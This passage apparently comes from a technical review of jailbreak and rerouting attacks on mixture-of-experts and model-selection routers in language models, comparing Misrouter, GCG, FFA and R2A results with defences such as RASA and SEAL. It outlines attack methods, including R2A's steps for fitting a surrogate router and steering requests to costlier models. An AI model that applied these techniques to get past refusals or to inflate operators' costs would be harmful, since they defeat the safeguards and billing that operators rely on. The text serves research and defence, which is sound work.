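Xu and Belguith attribute the success to a router that handles words and images in the same way. But the image encoder turns the picture into vectors that differ from those of the optimised tokens, and the paper includes no routing measurements for these models. The picture format may also have contributed, because it comes from earlier attacks that hide requests in pictures of text. Xu and Belguith don't say whether the baseline requests were also pictures. Putting plain requests and GCG strings into the same kind of picture would show how much the optimised string added.

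### Misrouter on six fine-tuned models

Fei and colleagues included other attacks in their grey-box test. They optimised prompts on six open models, then tested them on a fine-tuned relative of each. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench. FFA is the hand-written method that asks for a false but realistic answer.

| Surrogate | Target's specialism | Plain request | GCG | FFA | Misrouter | Misrouter with FFA |
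|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Italian | 0% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | Coding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | Mathematics | 0% | 32% | 0% | 48% | 80% |
| Mixtral | Human preferences | 6% | 18% | 88% | 22% | 94% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | How-to texts | 32% | 74% | 98% | 88% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | Mathematics | 10% | 46% | 90% | 58% | 94% |
| Average | | 8% | 29% | 47% | 38% | 69% |

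Misrouter beat GCG on every target, as it had on the surrogates, but it did not transfer better. Between the surrogates and the fine-tuned models, Misrouter's average ASR fell from 43% to 38% and GCG's from 31% to 29%, so Misrouter's lead shrank from 12 points to nine. If matching experts gave routing attacks a special advantage, Misrouter should have kept more of its success than GCG did. On gpt-oss-20b, where its lead had been most striking, Misrouter's ASR fell from 24% to 10%, or five successes in 50 requests, compared with two for GCG.

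Misrouter alone was also no better than the hand-written methods, which need no surrogate or optimisation. Its 38% average matched the WildPrompt collection's and was below Jailbroken's 43% and FFA's 47%.

Combining FFA with Misrouter gave the highest ASR on all six targets, and some of the gains are too large to be chance. On the Phi-3.5 target, FFA alone never succeeded, Misrouter alone succeeded on 48% of requests, and the combination succeeded on 80%. On the gpt-oss target, the combination succeeded on 15 of 50 requests (30%), which is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 44%. FFA supplies a natural-sounding pretext and Misrouter adds a string that the search has fitted to that pretext, so the two could plausibly complement each other.

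These gains don't show that steering the router helped, because Misrouter's search also maximises the probability of a compliant opening. Applying plain GCG to FFA prompts would be the right comparison, but Fei and colleagues don't report it. They also calculated routing loss only on the surrogates. They had no choice for commercial services, but these six targets are open models, so they could have checked whether the prompts still changed routing in them.

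The combination worked better on the fine-tuned models than on their surrogates, with an average success rate of 69% against 60%. FFA alone also rose, from 36% to 47%. Since its hand-written prompt isn't fitted to the surrogate, this increase suggests that the combination succeeded partly because many of the targets were easier to jailbreak.

Both attack studies tested two of the same targets, and their results differ on notux. RouteHijack's ASR fell from 75.1% on Mixtral to 41.7% on notux, while Misrouter's stayed at 22% and GCG's at 18%. Xu and Belguith may have used a more distant surrogate for this test, which could explain the difference. Their text names the instruction-tuned Mixtral, but their transfer table lists the base model. The studies also used different requests, and RouteHijack had to make one string work for all of its requests.

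### Why routing drift doesn't stop the attacks

The transfer results seem to conflict with the evidence of safety routing drift. Kim and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning changes how a model routes harmful requests. They measured this change at the last prompt token, which is also where RouteHijack is designed to steer the router.

The amount of drift probably differs with the kind of fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues saw the most drift after harmful fine-tuning, which can change a model a great deal. Fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples lowered the general-knowledge score of Mixtral-8x22B from 78.9% to 66.5% and that of gpt-oss-20b from 85.4% to 77.5%. Most of the targets in the transfer tests were fine-tuned for ordinary skills such as Italian or mathematics, which may have changed the router much less.

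Drift from fine-tuning may also help the attacker by moving harmful requests away from refusal-associated experts, as Kim and colleagues believe it does. The attack would then have less rerouting to do. Such drift would explain why hand-written prompts succeed more often on several fine-tuned models, but so would any other weakening of refusals.

Alternatively, routing may contribute little to the strings' success, in which case drift would hardly affect them. GCG's strong results in the grey-box test support this explanation. So do the experiments in which Zhang and colleagues removed most refusals while the router still chose largely the same experts.

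Researchers could test these explanations by putting the surrogate's router parameters back into a fine-tuned target. If the attack works through routing and drift weakens it, a string that had lost some of its effect should regain that effect. The test would be imperfect because fine-tuning also changes the vectors that reach the router.

SafeMoE's penalty on routing drift preserves a fine-tuned model's refusals of plain requests, but it might also make the model's routing easier to predict from the surrogate. If the attacks do depend on routing, this could help them transfer. Testing RouteHijack and Misrouter on models trained with and without the penalty would show which effect is larger.

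## Transfer to commercial APIs

The fine-tuned models in the previous section inherited their experts from the surrogate, but a commercial service usually runs a different model, on which prompts optimised to steer routing mostly stop working. In the most direct test, a black-box experiment by Fei and colleagues, Misrouter alone succeeded on about 4% of requests. A hand-written jailbreak alone succeeded on 35%, and adding Misrouter raised this to about 40%. The small improvement also appeared on a model without experts.

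The evidence is much better for attacks on routers that pick a whole model for each request than for attacks on mixture-of-experts routers. Several commercial services tell customers which model answered, so an attacker can see at once whether the routing changed.

### Six services and their surrogates

Fei and colleagues paired each of six commercial targets with an open MoE model from the same developer as its surrogate. The table lists the pairs, the number of experts each surrogate selects per token, and Misrouter's ASR on AdvBench for the surrogate and the service.

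| Service | Surrogate | Experts selected in the surrogate | ASR on the surrogate | ASR on the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 24% | 0% |
| Qwen-Plus (Alibaba) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 2% | 0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 52% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-2512 (Mistral AI) | Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 22% | 10% |
| Qwen-Turbo (Alibaba) | Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60, plus 4 shared | 96% | 8% |
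| DeepSeek-Chat-V3-0324 (DeepSeek) | DeepSeek-MoE | 6 of 64, plus 2 shared | 62% | 2% |

Misrouter's average attack success rate was 43% on the surrogates, 38% on the fine-tuned models and 4% on the services. The gap between surrogate and service was widest for Alibaba's models, where the attack worked on 48 of 50 requests to Qwen1.5-MoE but only four of 50 to Qwen-Turbo.

Sharing a developer connects two models only loosely. Mixtral came out in 2023 and Mistral-Large-2512, judging by its name, in December 2025. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that a service may also differ from its surrogate in depth, routing design and system prompt.

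The judge was again Llama-Guard-3-8B, which is a problem for evaluating FFA, the hand-written method that asks for a false but realistic procedure. FFA is dangerous when the model treats such a request as harmless and reveals the real steps. If the model gives false steps, as asked, a classifier that only looks for unsafe content may still count the answer as a success. Fei and colleagues don't report checking whether the answers were accurate. The problem affects FFA with and without Misrouter, so it casts more doubt on the absolute success rates than on the difference between them.

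### What worked on the services

Each cell in the next table gives the ASR on AdvBench, followed by the ASR on StrongREJECT, both in percent.

| Attack | GPT-4o mini | Qwen-Plus | Phi-4 | Mistral-Large | Qwen-Turbo | DeepSeek-Chat-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 6.7 | 2 / 1.7 | 2 / 0 |
| GCG | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1.7 | 0 / 1.7 |
| FFA | 2 / 5.0 | 0 / 1.7 | 0 / 0 | 92 / 93.3 | 20 / 28.3 | 96 / 83.3 |
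| Jailbroken | 12 / 11.7 | 0 / 3.3 | 0 / 3.3 | 86 / 75.0 | 20 / 25.0 | 30 / 20.0 |
| WildPrompt | 0 / 1.7 | 4 / 1.7 | 0 / 1.7 | 96 / 91.7 | 22 / 21.7 | 32 / 20.0 |
| Misrouter | 0 / 1.7 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 1.7 | 10 / 8.3 | 8 / 5.0 | 2 / 3.3 |
| Misrouter with FFA | 18 / 5.0 | 6 / 8.3 | 10 / 3.3 | 96 / 93.3 | 26 / 31.7 | 96 / 85.0 |

An attack's success depends more on the service it targets than on almost anything the attacker does. All three hand-written methods worked on at least 75% of requests to Mistral-Large, but none worked on more than 4% of requests to Qwen-Plus or Phi-4.

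The rates are again consistent with 50 requests from AdvBench and 60 from StrongREJECT, so each attack had about 660 attempts across the six services. Converting the percentages back into counts gives 10 successes for plain requests, 2 for GCG and 25 for Misrouter.

Misrouter's prompts transferred better than GCG's, as the gap of 25 to 2 is too large to put down to chance. But GCG is a poor baseline here, because its strings did worse than adding nothing at all. Compared with plain requests, Misrouter gained only 15 successes in 660. The two methods also differ in more than their objectives. Fei and colleagues describe GCG's string as following the request and Misrouter's as coming before it, which might affect how well each transfers.

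### The headline improvement

In their introduction, Fei and colleagues report that Misrouter with FFA raised average ASR to 39.7%, from 20.8% for existing attacks. The lower figure is an average over four attacks with very different results. Counting all 660 attempts, GCG succeeded 0.3% of the time, Jailbroken 23.8%, WildPrompt 24.2% and FFA 35.2%. Including GCG lowers the average by about seven points, and an attacker who had all four would be unlikely to pick one at random.

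Misrouter was added to FFA, so FFA without Misrouter is the natural baseline. It succeeded on 232 requests and the combination on 262, an improvement of 4.5 percentage points rather than 19. (Averaging the 12 rates in the table instead of pooling the requests gives 35.1% and 39.9%.)

The improvement is small but fairly consistent. The combination beat FFA in nine of the 12 pairings of service and request set, and tied in the other three. If the added string had no effect and the pairings were independent, all nine differences would favour the combination only about one time in 500.

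The 39.7% average also hides how much the results vary between services. Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-Chat-V3, the two permissive services, account for 203 of the combination's 262 successes. FFA alone had 200 on these two, so Misrouter could add almost nothing. On the other four services, which were more resistant, adding Misrouter nearly doubled the successes, from 32 to 59 in 440 attempts (7% to 13%).

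The samples for individual services are too small to support strong conclusions. The most striking result is for GPT-4o mini on AdvBench, where FFA succeeded in one of 50 attempts and the combination in nine. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though nine successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 31%. On StrongREJECT, however, each attack succeeded in three of 60 attempts. Across both sets, the combination succeeded 12 times on GPT-4o mini, while Jailbroken, which uses no surrogate or optimisation, succeeded 13 times.

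Fei and colleagues acknowledge that Jailbroken did better on GPT-4o mini with StrongREJECT. They highlight a 2.5-fold improvement over the best existing attack on Qwen-Plus, from two successes to five. They report no error margins or repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the counts would change if they sent the same prompts again.

### A target without experts

Fei and colleagues class Phi-4 as an MoE model, but Microsoft Research's *Phi-4 Model Card* describes it as a dense transformer with 14 billion parameters. *Phi-4*, Microsoft's catalogue page for the version it hosts, also calls the model dense. The confusion may have come from a citation, since Fei and colleagues cite *Phi-4 Technical Report* by Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024) for both Phi-4 and its surrogate, Phi-3.5-MoE.

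The error makes Phi-4 an accidental control, because the model has no router to steer. FFA alone never succeeded on Phi-4 in 110 attempts, and adding Misrouter produced seven successes. Adding it to FFA also produced eight more successes on GPT-4o mini, seven on Qwen-Plus, five on Qwen-Turbo, two on Mistral-Large and one on DeepSeek-Chat-V3. Misrouter alone succeeded four times on Phi-4, once on GPT-4o mini and never on Qwen-Plus.

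Strings optimised to steer experts in Phi-3.5-MoE therefore worked about as well against Phi-4, a dense model, as similar strings did against the commercial services that may have experts. This is the experiment's strongest evidence on how the attack works, and it weighs against routing as the mechanism. However, the counts are small, and an attack that works without routing in Phi-4 could still work partly through routing in Qwen-Plus.

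It is also unclear which of the other gains could involve routing. The largest gain was on GPT-4o mini, whose architecture is undisclosed. Fei and colleagues don't say whether they tested the Qwen2.5 versions of Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Turbo, which Alibaba has confirmed are MoE models.

The routing objective may also have helped by leaving the search less freedom to overfit to the surrogate, as GCG seemed to do in the tests of Zou and colleagues. The resulting prompts might then transfer better to any model, dense or MoE. That would be useful to an attacker, but the improvement would come from the prompt search and would not imply a weakness in the target's router.

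### Does routing transfer more easily than output?

Fei and colleagues offer a different explanation for Misrouter's advantage over GCG. GCG optimises the surrogate's output, which depends on everything the active experts compute together and is therefore specific to that model. They argue that routing is a simpler, lower-dimensional decision, so a prompt that steers it should keep more of its effect on a related model.

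In gpt-oss-20b, the router in each layer produces 32 scores for a token, while the model's output is a probability for each of 201,088 possible next tokens. Having fewer numbers to control makes routing easier to steer on the surrogate, but it doesn't make those numbers correspond to anything in the target. The agreeable opening phrase that GCG aims for means the same in every model, whereas a high probability for expert 17 has a meaning only in one model and its descendants. Routing objectives should therefore transfer worse than output objectives between models trained separately.

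The explanation could still hold if separately trained models develop experts with similar roles and their routers respond to similar features of a text. A string that moved the surrogate away from its refusal-associated experts might then do the same in the target, even though the two models index their experts differently and have different numbers of them. Models that learn from similar text might well develop such similarities, but the experiment does not measure them.

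The explanation also implies that strings optimised only for routing should transfer better than strings optimised only for output, which would be easy to test. Fei and colleagues produced both kinds on Qwen1.5-MoE when they tested the parts of their method separately, but they don't report sending the routing-only strings to Qwen-Turbo.

The paper's measurements on the surrogates give the explanation little support. Adding Misrouter to FFA lowered the routing loss on gpt-oss-20b by less than 1% on both request sets, but it brought eight extra successes on GPT-4o mini with the first set and none with the second. On Qwen3 it lowered the loss by 10% to 11%, and Qwen-Plus showed three and four extra successes. Losses on different surrogates are on different scales, so this is only a rough check, but the size of the gain doesn't seem to follow the size of the routing change.

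Customers can't see the routing inside these services. DeepSeek-Chat-V3 is a partial exception because DeepSeek has published the model's weights, so a researcher with enough hardware could record its routing directly. But adding Misrouter to FFA produced only one more success on that model, so there is little improvement that routing could explain.

Even where routing is hidden, a researcher could run further controls by putting random tokens, tokens optimised with GCG's objective alone, or Misrouter's tokens in front of the same FFA prompts. The random tokens would show whether any odd text in front of the prompt helps, and comparing the GCG tokens with Misrouter's would isolate the effect of the routing term. This test would need far more requests than the original. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between an ASR of 13% and one of 7%, it would need nearly 400 requests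 per version. Deliberately including a model known to be dense would take little extra work.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication yet. The targets whose versions are clear date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the commercial models released since then.

### Suggestions for a stronger attack

Fei and colleagues regard the search method as the main limitation. GCG-style search produces unnatural text, which tends to transfer poorly when the target differs much from the surrogate. They suggest generating natural-sounding prompts by other means and using the surrogate's routing loss only to pick the most promising ones.

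Their tables give the surrogate's routing loss for each of the three hand-written methods, which allows a rough check of this idea. On DeepSeek-MoE, FFA had the highest loss on AdvBench, yet it succeeded on 96% of requests to DeepSeek-Chat-V3, compared with 30% and 32% for the other two. On gpt-oss-20b, Jailbroken had the highest loss, and it was the most successful on GPT-4o mini. An attacker who picked the method with the lowest loss would have missed the most successful one both times. Routing loss might be more informative for ranking variants of a single method, since those differ less in style.

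They also propose optimising on several surrogates at once, as Zou and colleagues did with mixed results. This is harder for a routing attack because the experts of different surrogates don't correspond, so the attacker has to profile each surrogate separately and find one string that lowers every model's routing loss. Such a string, if one exists, would be better evidence that separately trained routers respond to common features than any result from a single surrogate.

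### Routers that choose between models

When a service routes requests to either a cheap model or an expensive one, an attacker may want the expensive model every time, to get around a pricing tier or to run up the operator's costs. The router reads each request once, before any model starts answering.

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues tested such an attack on commercial services in *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025). They optimised 10 strings against each of four open routers and attached them to 72 conversational questions. On one of the services, Unify, they chose GPT-4o and Mixtral as the two models and set the balance between quality and cost so that 49% of the unaltered questions went to GPT-4o.

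The strings moved 79% to 91% of the remaining questions up to GPT-4o, depending on which open router the strings came from, and no question moved down. The cost of answering the whole set rose from 13 cents to between 21 and 23 cents.

Another service, NotDiamond, was harder to influence. It sent 82% of the unaltered questions to GPT-4o. The strings moved 15% to 21% of the others up to GPT-4o, but 1% to 3% moved down, so the overall share hardly changed. When Shafran and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1-mini, NotDiamond sent only 54% of the unaltered questions to the stronger model, which left more room for the attack. The strings still moved up only 13% to 16% of the rest.

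Both tests measure transfer in the sense used for Misrouter, because the search received no feedback from the services. The routers had little in common beyond their purpose. Even among the open routers, success varied with the pairing. On general-knowledge questions, strings from one router rerouted between 16% and 82% of the eligible questions on another.

### Fitting the surrogate to the target

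R2A, which Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026) present in *Route to Rome Attack*, removes much of this uncertainty by building a surrogate for each target. It relies on the fact that OpenRouter, NotDiamond and similar services report which model handled each request. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker sends 120 ordinary requests to the service and notes which model answers each one. On OpenRouter, this cost 98 cents.
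2. The attacker trains a surrogate router to make the same choices.
3. A search like GCG's looks for a single string that makes the surrogate prefer expensive models on many different requests.

With only 120 examples, a router trained from nothing would learn little. The surrogate therefore combines several open routers with one small new router:

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}\left(\alpha_0 z_0 + \sum_{i} \alpha_i z_i\right)$$

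Here $z_0$ holds the new router's scores for the service's models, and each $z_i$ holds an open router's scores, converted to the same list of models. The weights $\alpha$ are nonnegative and sum to one. Training adjusts them to give more weight to open routers that resemble the target. Suppose the new router scores a cheap and an expensive model at 2 and 1, an open router scores them at 0 and 1, and the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The combined scores are then 0.5 and 1.0, and the surrogate predicts the expensive model with probability 0.62.

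Fitting the surrogate to the target made a large difference. On the open router RouteLLM-BERT, the share of requests sent to the expensive model rose from 58% to 87% when Tang and colleagues increased the number of observed choices from 80 to 120. On RouterDC, another open router, leaving out the small trainable router cut the share from 83% to 30%. Tang and colleagues always excluded the target from the open routers they used to build the surrogate.

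The table shows the share of requests that OpenRouter sent to expensive models. The middle column shows the results Tang and colleagues got when they re-ran the earlier attack by Shafran and colleagues. R2A's search used requests like those in the first three rows but none like those in the last three.

| Requests | No attack | Earlier attack | R2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 12% | 28% | 89% |
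| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 37% | 91% | 88% |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 32% | 71% | 79% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | 57% | 54% | 61% |
| RouterArena (mixed tasks) | 25% | 20% | 93% |
| Average | 27% | 44% | 74% |

Tang and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they include requests that would have gone to an expensive model anyway, so only the increase over the rate without an attack measures the attack's effect. That increase is hard to estimate for the first three sets, because the share of requests OpenRouter sent to an expensive model without an attack varied widely over three runs. On GSM8K, this share averaged 37% with a standard deviation of 53 points, which is possible only if one run sent nearly every request to an expensive model. The last three sets did not vary in this way, and the attack's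 effect on them ranged from small on ArenaHard to very large on RouterArena.

The cost per token rose 2.7 times on MMLU and 2.9 times on RouterArena. RouterArena answers also became about twice as long, so the cost per request there probably rose more than 2.9 times. On SimpleQA, answers became half as long.

### When the attacker can't see the routing

R2A depends on information that an outside attacker can't get from an MoE router. API invoices don't show which experts processed a token, so the attacker can't collect examples of the target's routing and fit a surrogate to them. The surrogate would also have to learn far more than one choice per request. Misrouter's users therefore have to assume that the surrogate resembles the target, without being able to check.

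Visible routing also makes the attack on model choice easier to evaluate. If a request goes to the cheap model without the string and to the expensive one with it, the string has changed the routing. With Misrouter, only the answer is visible, and it could have changed for many reasons. Huang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they timed RepetitionCurse on commercial services.

The evidence from Tang and colleagues' test of GPT-5 is weaker because the routing was hidden. In Auto mode, the GPT-5 web interface automatically selects whether to reply at once or reason first, and it didn't show which it had selected. Tang and colleagues therefore had no routing choices to fit a surrogate to, so they attached the string they had optimised for OpenRouter to 50 questions.

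They then looked for indirect signs that GPT-5 was reasoning more often. Another language model compared answers given with and without the string, and preferred those given with it in 32 of 50 cases (64%). Fifty tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 15.

The other, stronger sign came from a simple classifier that Tang and colleagues trained to recognise the vocabulary of GPT-5's reasoning mode. On average, it scored known reasoning answers 0.87 and known instant answers 0.23. Answers in Auto mode averaged 0.41 without the string and 0.69 with it. If these averages reflect only the mix of the two modes, the share of questions answered in reasoning mode rose from roughly 28% to 72%.

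The string might also have changed the wording of the answers directly. Tang and colleagues checked for side effects by adding strings to 30 mathematics questions for a fixed GPT-4 model, and accuracy didn't fall. But the test didn't measure style, and it used strings optimised for two other routers. In one example, GPT-5 answered immediately without the string and reasoned for 51 seconds with it. Reporting these times for all 50 questions would have been more convincing than either indirect measure.

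None of these experiments tried to weaken refusals. Tang and colleagues note that someone might want to steer requests to a particular model for reasons such as speed or safety, but they did not study such cases. An attacker could look for the model on a service's list that refuses least and direct harmful requests to it. Mistral-Large and Qwen-Plus responded very differently to the same jailbreaks, so the choice of model could matter far more than anything Misrouter achieved by trying to change which experts were used.

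## Defences for routing and what they cost

Retraining experts to refuse has been the most effective defence against these attacks, and much more effective than correcting only the router. On open models, such training can stop nearly all the jailbreaks it covers with little effect on general knowledge or mathematics, but it also makes the models refuse harmless questions more often. Researchers have tested few of these defences against an attacker who knows about them.

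SafeMoE's penalty preserves existing refusals during fine-tuning, and a larger expert capacity protects other users in a batch, but neither gives a model new resistance to jailbreaks.

### A shortcut in safety training

To make a model resist jailbreaks, a developer can collect successful ones and fine-tune all the model's parameters so that it refuses them. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* identifies a weakness in this approach. Suppose jailbreaks usually activate expert 3, which helps write harmful answers, while expert 2 reliably refuses. Training can change what expert 3 computes, or it can change the router so that these jailbreaks go to expert 2. Either change reduces the training error, but changing the router leaves expert 3 as it was, so a new jailbreak that reaches it may still work.

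To look for this shortcut in OLMoE, the researchers recorded which experts the original model selected while processing each jailbreak prompt. They forced the fine-tuned model to use the same experts on the prompt, then let it write the answer with its own routing. They repeated this with a model trained by RASA, their proposed remedy. FlipAttack scrambles the characters of a request, DeepInception hides it inside nested stories, and Persuasion rewrites it as a persuasive appeal. The table gives the share of answers that a language-model judge rated harmless.

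| Jailbreak | Original model | All parameters fine-tuned | The same, with original routing | RASA | RASA, with original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

This comes close to separating the selection of experts from what they compute, because the prompt and the parameters stay the same and only the selection on the prompt changes. In the fully fine-tuned model, the selection evidently mattered a great deal. Forced routing can damage answers, but a judge would normally rate gibberish as harmless, so damage alone is unlikely to explain the drop in safety. The model was still safer than the original on all three jailbreaks, so training must also have changed something besides the routing. Restoring the routing on Mixtral had a similar effect, lowering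 safety by about 40 percentage points.

The experiment lacks a control with an equally large but random change in routing. Full fine-tuning had moved the router's probabilities five to nine times as far as RASA had, so restoring the original routing disturbed the fully fine-tuned model more. In the study's comparisons, full fine-tuning also made OLMoE refuse 72% to 100% of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, and in one case accuracy on school mathematics fell to 1%. Developers normally mix ordinary requests into safety training to prevent this, and the shortcut may be less important in models trained that way.

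### How RASA retrains the experts

RASA needs pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request. The model must refuse the plain version and answer the jailbreak version. Training then alternates between experts and router:

1. For each expert, RASA subtracts how often the router selects it on the plain versions from how often it selects it on the jailbreaks. An expert active on 12% of jailbreaks and 4% of plain requests scores 0.08.
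2. With the router frozen, RASA trains the highest-scoring experts, about 10–15% of those in each layer, to answer the jailbreaks with refusals.
3. With the experts frozen, RASA trains the router to treat each jailbreak more like the plain request. The penalty is the KL divergence between the average router probabilities for the two versions.

The process repeats for three rounds, each time with pairs that still meet the conditions. The third step keeps a jailbreak's odd wording from routing it to experts that the second step missed.

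Nearly all the protection comes from the second step. When the researchers trained only OLMoE's router, the share of harmless answers was 18% on FlipAttack and 8% on DeepInception, both below the original model's. When they trained only the experts, the share was between 88% and 100% on the jailbreak used in training. Copying the retrained experts into the original model, with its router and attention unchanged, raised the share from 10% to 74%. These results agree with earlier evidence that refusals can arise inside experts without much change in how the router selects them.

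Choosing the right experts seems to matter more for avoiding needless refusals than for protection. Training the same number of random experts stopped the jailbreak used in training just as well, but refusals of harmless questions were 22 to 72 percentage points higher than with RASA. The RASA study attributes this apparent safety mainly to the routing shortcut. However, it reports the restoration test only for RASA and full fine-tuning, and training random experts may instead have made the model refuse too broadly.

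### What RASA achieves and what it costs

The next table shows the results of training with RASA on all three jailbreaks together. The last row comes from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

| Measure | OLMoE before | OLMoE after | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers, FlipAttack | 47% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
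| Harmless answers, DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Harmless answers, Persuasion | 24% | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 38% | 42% | 74% | 81% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62% | 71% | 94% | 92% |
| Safe questions refused | 17% | 24% | 5% | 24% |

RASA's main drawback is over-refusal. With it, Qwen3 refused almost five times as many safe questions as before, although the rate on everyday requests would probably be much lower, because few of them sound dangerous. The gains on MMLU and GSM8K are unlikely to reflect better ability, since RASA adds no general training data. The method needs a modest amount of computing. For Qwen3, finding the experts took about an hour and a half on one GPU, and each training round took about nine minutes on four GPUs.

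RASA protects unevenly against jailbreak styles outside its training data. After training on DeepInception alone, Qwen3 gave harmless answers to only 2% of FlipAttack prompts and 19% of Persuasion prompts. Training OLMoE on Persuasion raised its share of harmless answers to DeepInception prompts from 10% to 58%. After training on all three styles, OLMoE gave harmless answers to 87% to 99% of new requests from StrongREJECT. RASA therefore works well on new requests in familiar styles, but developers can't rely on it to stop a new style.

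The results don't depend much on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 93% to 96% of OLMoE's answers harmless, a few points lower than the ratings from GPT-4o mini, the original judge.

### Training the experts that always run

RASA has to decide which of many experts to retrain. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, avoided the choice by training only shared experts, which process every token. If $S$ stands for the shared expert and $T$ for the set of routed experts that the router selects, the output of a layer is

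$$y = S(x) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

Meng and colleagues describe the shared expert as an anchor for safety that doesn't depend on the router, because a prompt can change $T$ but can't remove $S(x)$. However, the prompt can still change $x$, and therefore the shared expert's output. An attack that works through attention could weaken the refusal signal from $S$ without manipulating the router.

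SEAL adds small trainable matrices to the shared experts, amounting to 0.06% to 0.25% of a model's parameters. Training uses 41,251 pairs of safer and less safe answers to the same request. If $p$ is the probability of an answer under the trained model and $p^0$ its probability under the original, training increases the margin

$$m = \ln \frac{p_{\text{safe}}}{p^0_{\text{safe}}} - \ln \frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}}{p^0_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

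Doubling the probability of the safe answer and halving that of the unsafe one gives a margin of about 1.39. A second version, SEAL++, adds a penalty for changing neurons that already respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts.

The table shows the ASR before and after SEAL. The jailbreaks are fixed prompts from public collections, and the harmful fine-tuning used 300 examples. Ability is average accuracy on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

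| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 86.9% → 74.3% | 49.9% → 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% | 43.9% → 43.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 77.8% → 48.9% | 61.5% → 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 47.1% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

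SEAL made three models much more likely to refuse plain harmful requests, but between a quarter and well over half of jailbreaks still worked. It lowered the average score on five ability tests by less than one point. None of those tests measures refusals of harmless questions, which were the main drawback of RASA.

On Qwen1.5-MoE, training shared experts was more effective than training a similar number of parameters in routed ones. SEAL++ reduced ASR on plain requests from 27.5% to 13.1%, compared with 22.2% when Meng and colleagues trained the three highest-ranked routed experts. Training both reduced it to 8.2%. On jailbreaks, however, ASR was higher after training both than after training shared experts alone (61.8% against 56.5%).

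Meng and colleagues report in their abstract that combining SEAL with router-level defences reduces the attack success rate to 4.8%. But that figure comes from the experiment in which they trained shared and routed experts on one model and then disabled neurons in both. That experiment didn't include a defence that changes the router, and elsewhere they list testing SEAL with such defences as future work.

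SEAL can't protect models that have no shared experts, which include Mixtral, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### Misrouter's two countermeasures

Fei and colleagues tried two defences against their own attack. They apparently used Qwen1.5-MoE, since the undefended results match those for that model. The first defence gives extra safety training to experts that are rarely active on harmful requests, on the assumption that they have learned less about refusing. The second adds a fixed amount to the router scores of experts associated with refusal, so they run more often.

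| Defence | ASR on AdvBench | ASR on StrongREJECT | Routing loss on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 80.0% | 3.78 |
| Further training of weakly aligned experts | 30.0% | 26.7% | 3.64 |
| Higher scores for refusal-associated experts | 44.0% | 41.7% | 6.26 |

Fei and colleagues call this limited mitigation and write that the defences "do not substantially reduce ASR", but the second claim doesn't fit their figures. Further training prevented about two-thirds of the successful attacks (33 of 48 on AdvBench and 32 of 48 on StrongREJECT), and raising the scores prevented about half. "Limited" is reasonable if it refers to the remaining risk, because an attack that works on three requests in ten is still serious. Plain AdvBench requests never succeeded on this model, even without a defence.

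After further training, the attack's routing was slightly closer to its target pattern than before, yet most attempts failed. This suggests that the training worked by changing what the experts compute. Raising the scores pushed the routing loss to 6.26, far above the 3.95 of a plain request on the undefended model, but the attack still succeeded 44% of the time. If Fei and colleagues used the same expert preferences for all these losses, Misrouter doesn't need favourable routing to succeed.

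Fei and colleagues expected both defences to have serious drawbacks, but their table doesn't report effects on ordinary ability or over-refusal. They argue that training many experts takes a lot of computation and makes the experts less specialised. RASA's training times suggest that computation need not be a major obstacle, though Fei and colleagues may have needed to train more experts. Their concern about raising scores is more plausible, because forcing experts on or off with SteerMoE considerably reduced general knowledge in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

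### Spreading refusal and watching router scores

Xu and colleagues propose two other defences against RouteHijack but tested neither. One is to spread refusal over more experts, so that steering tokens away from a few of them would have less effect.

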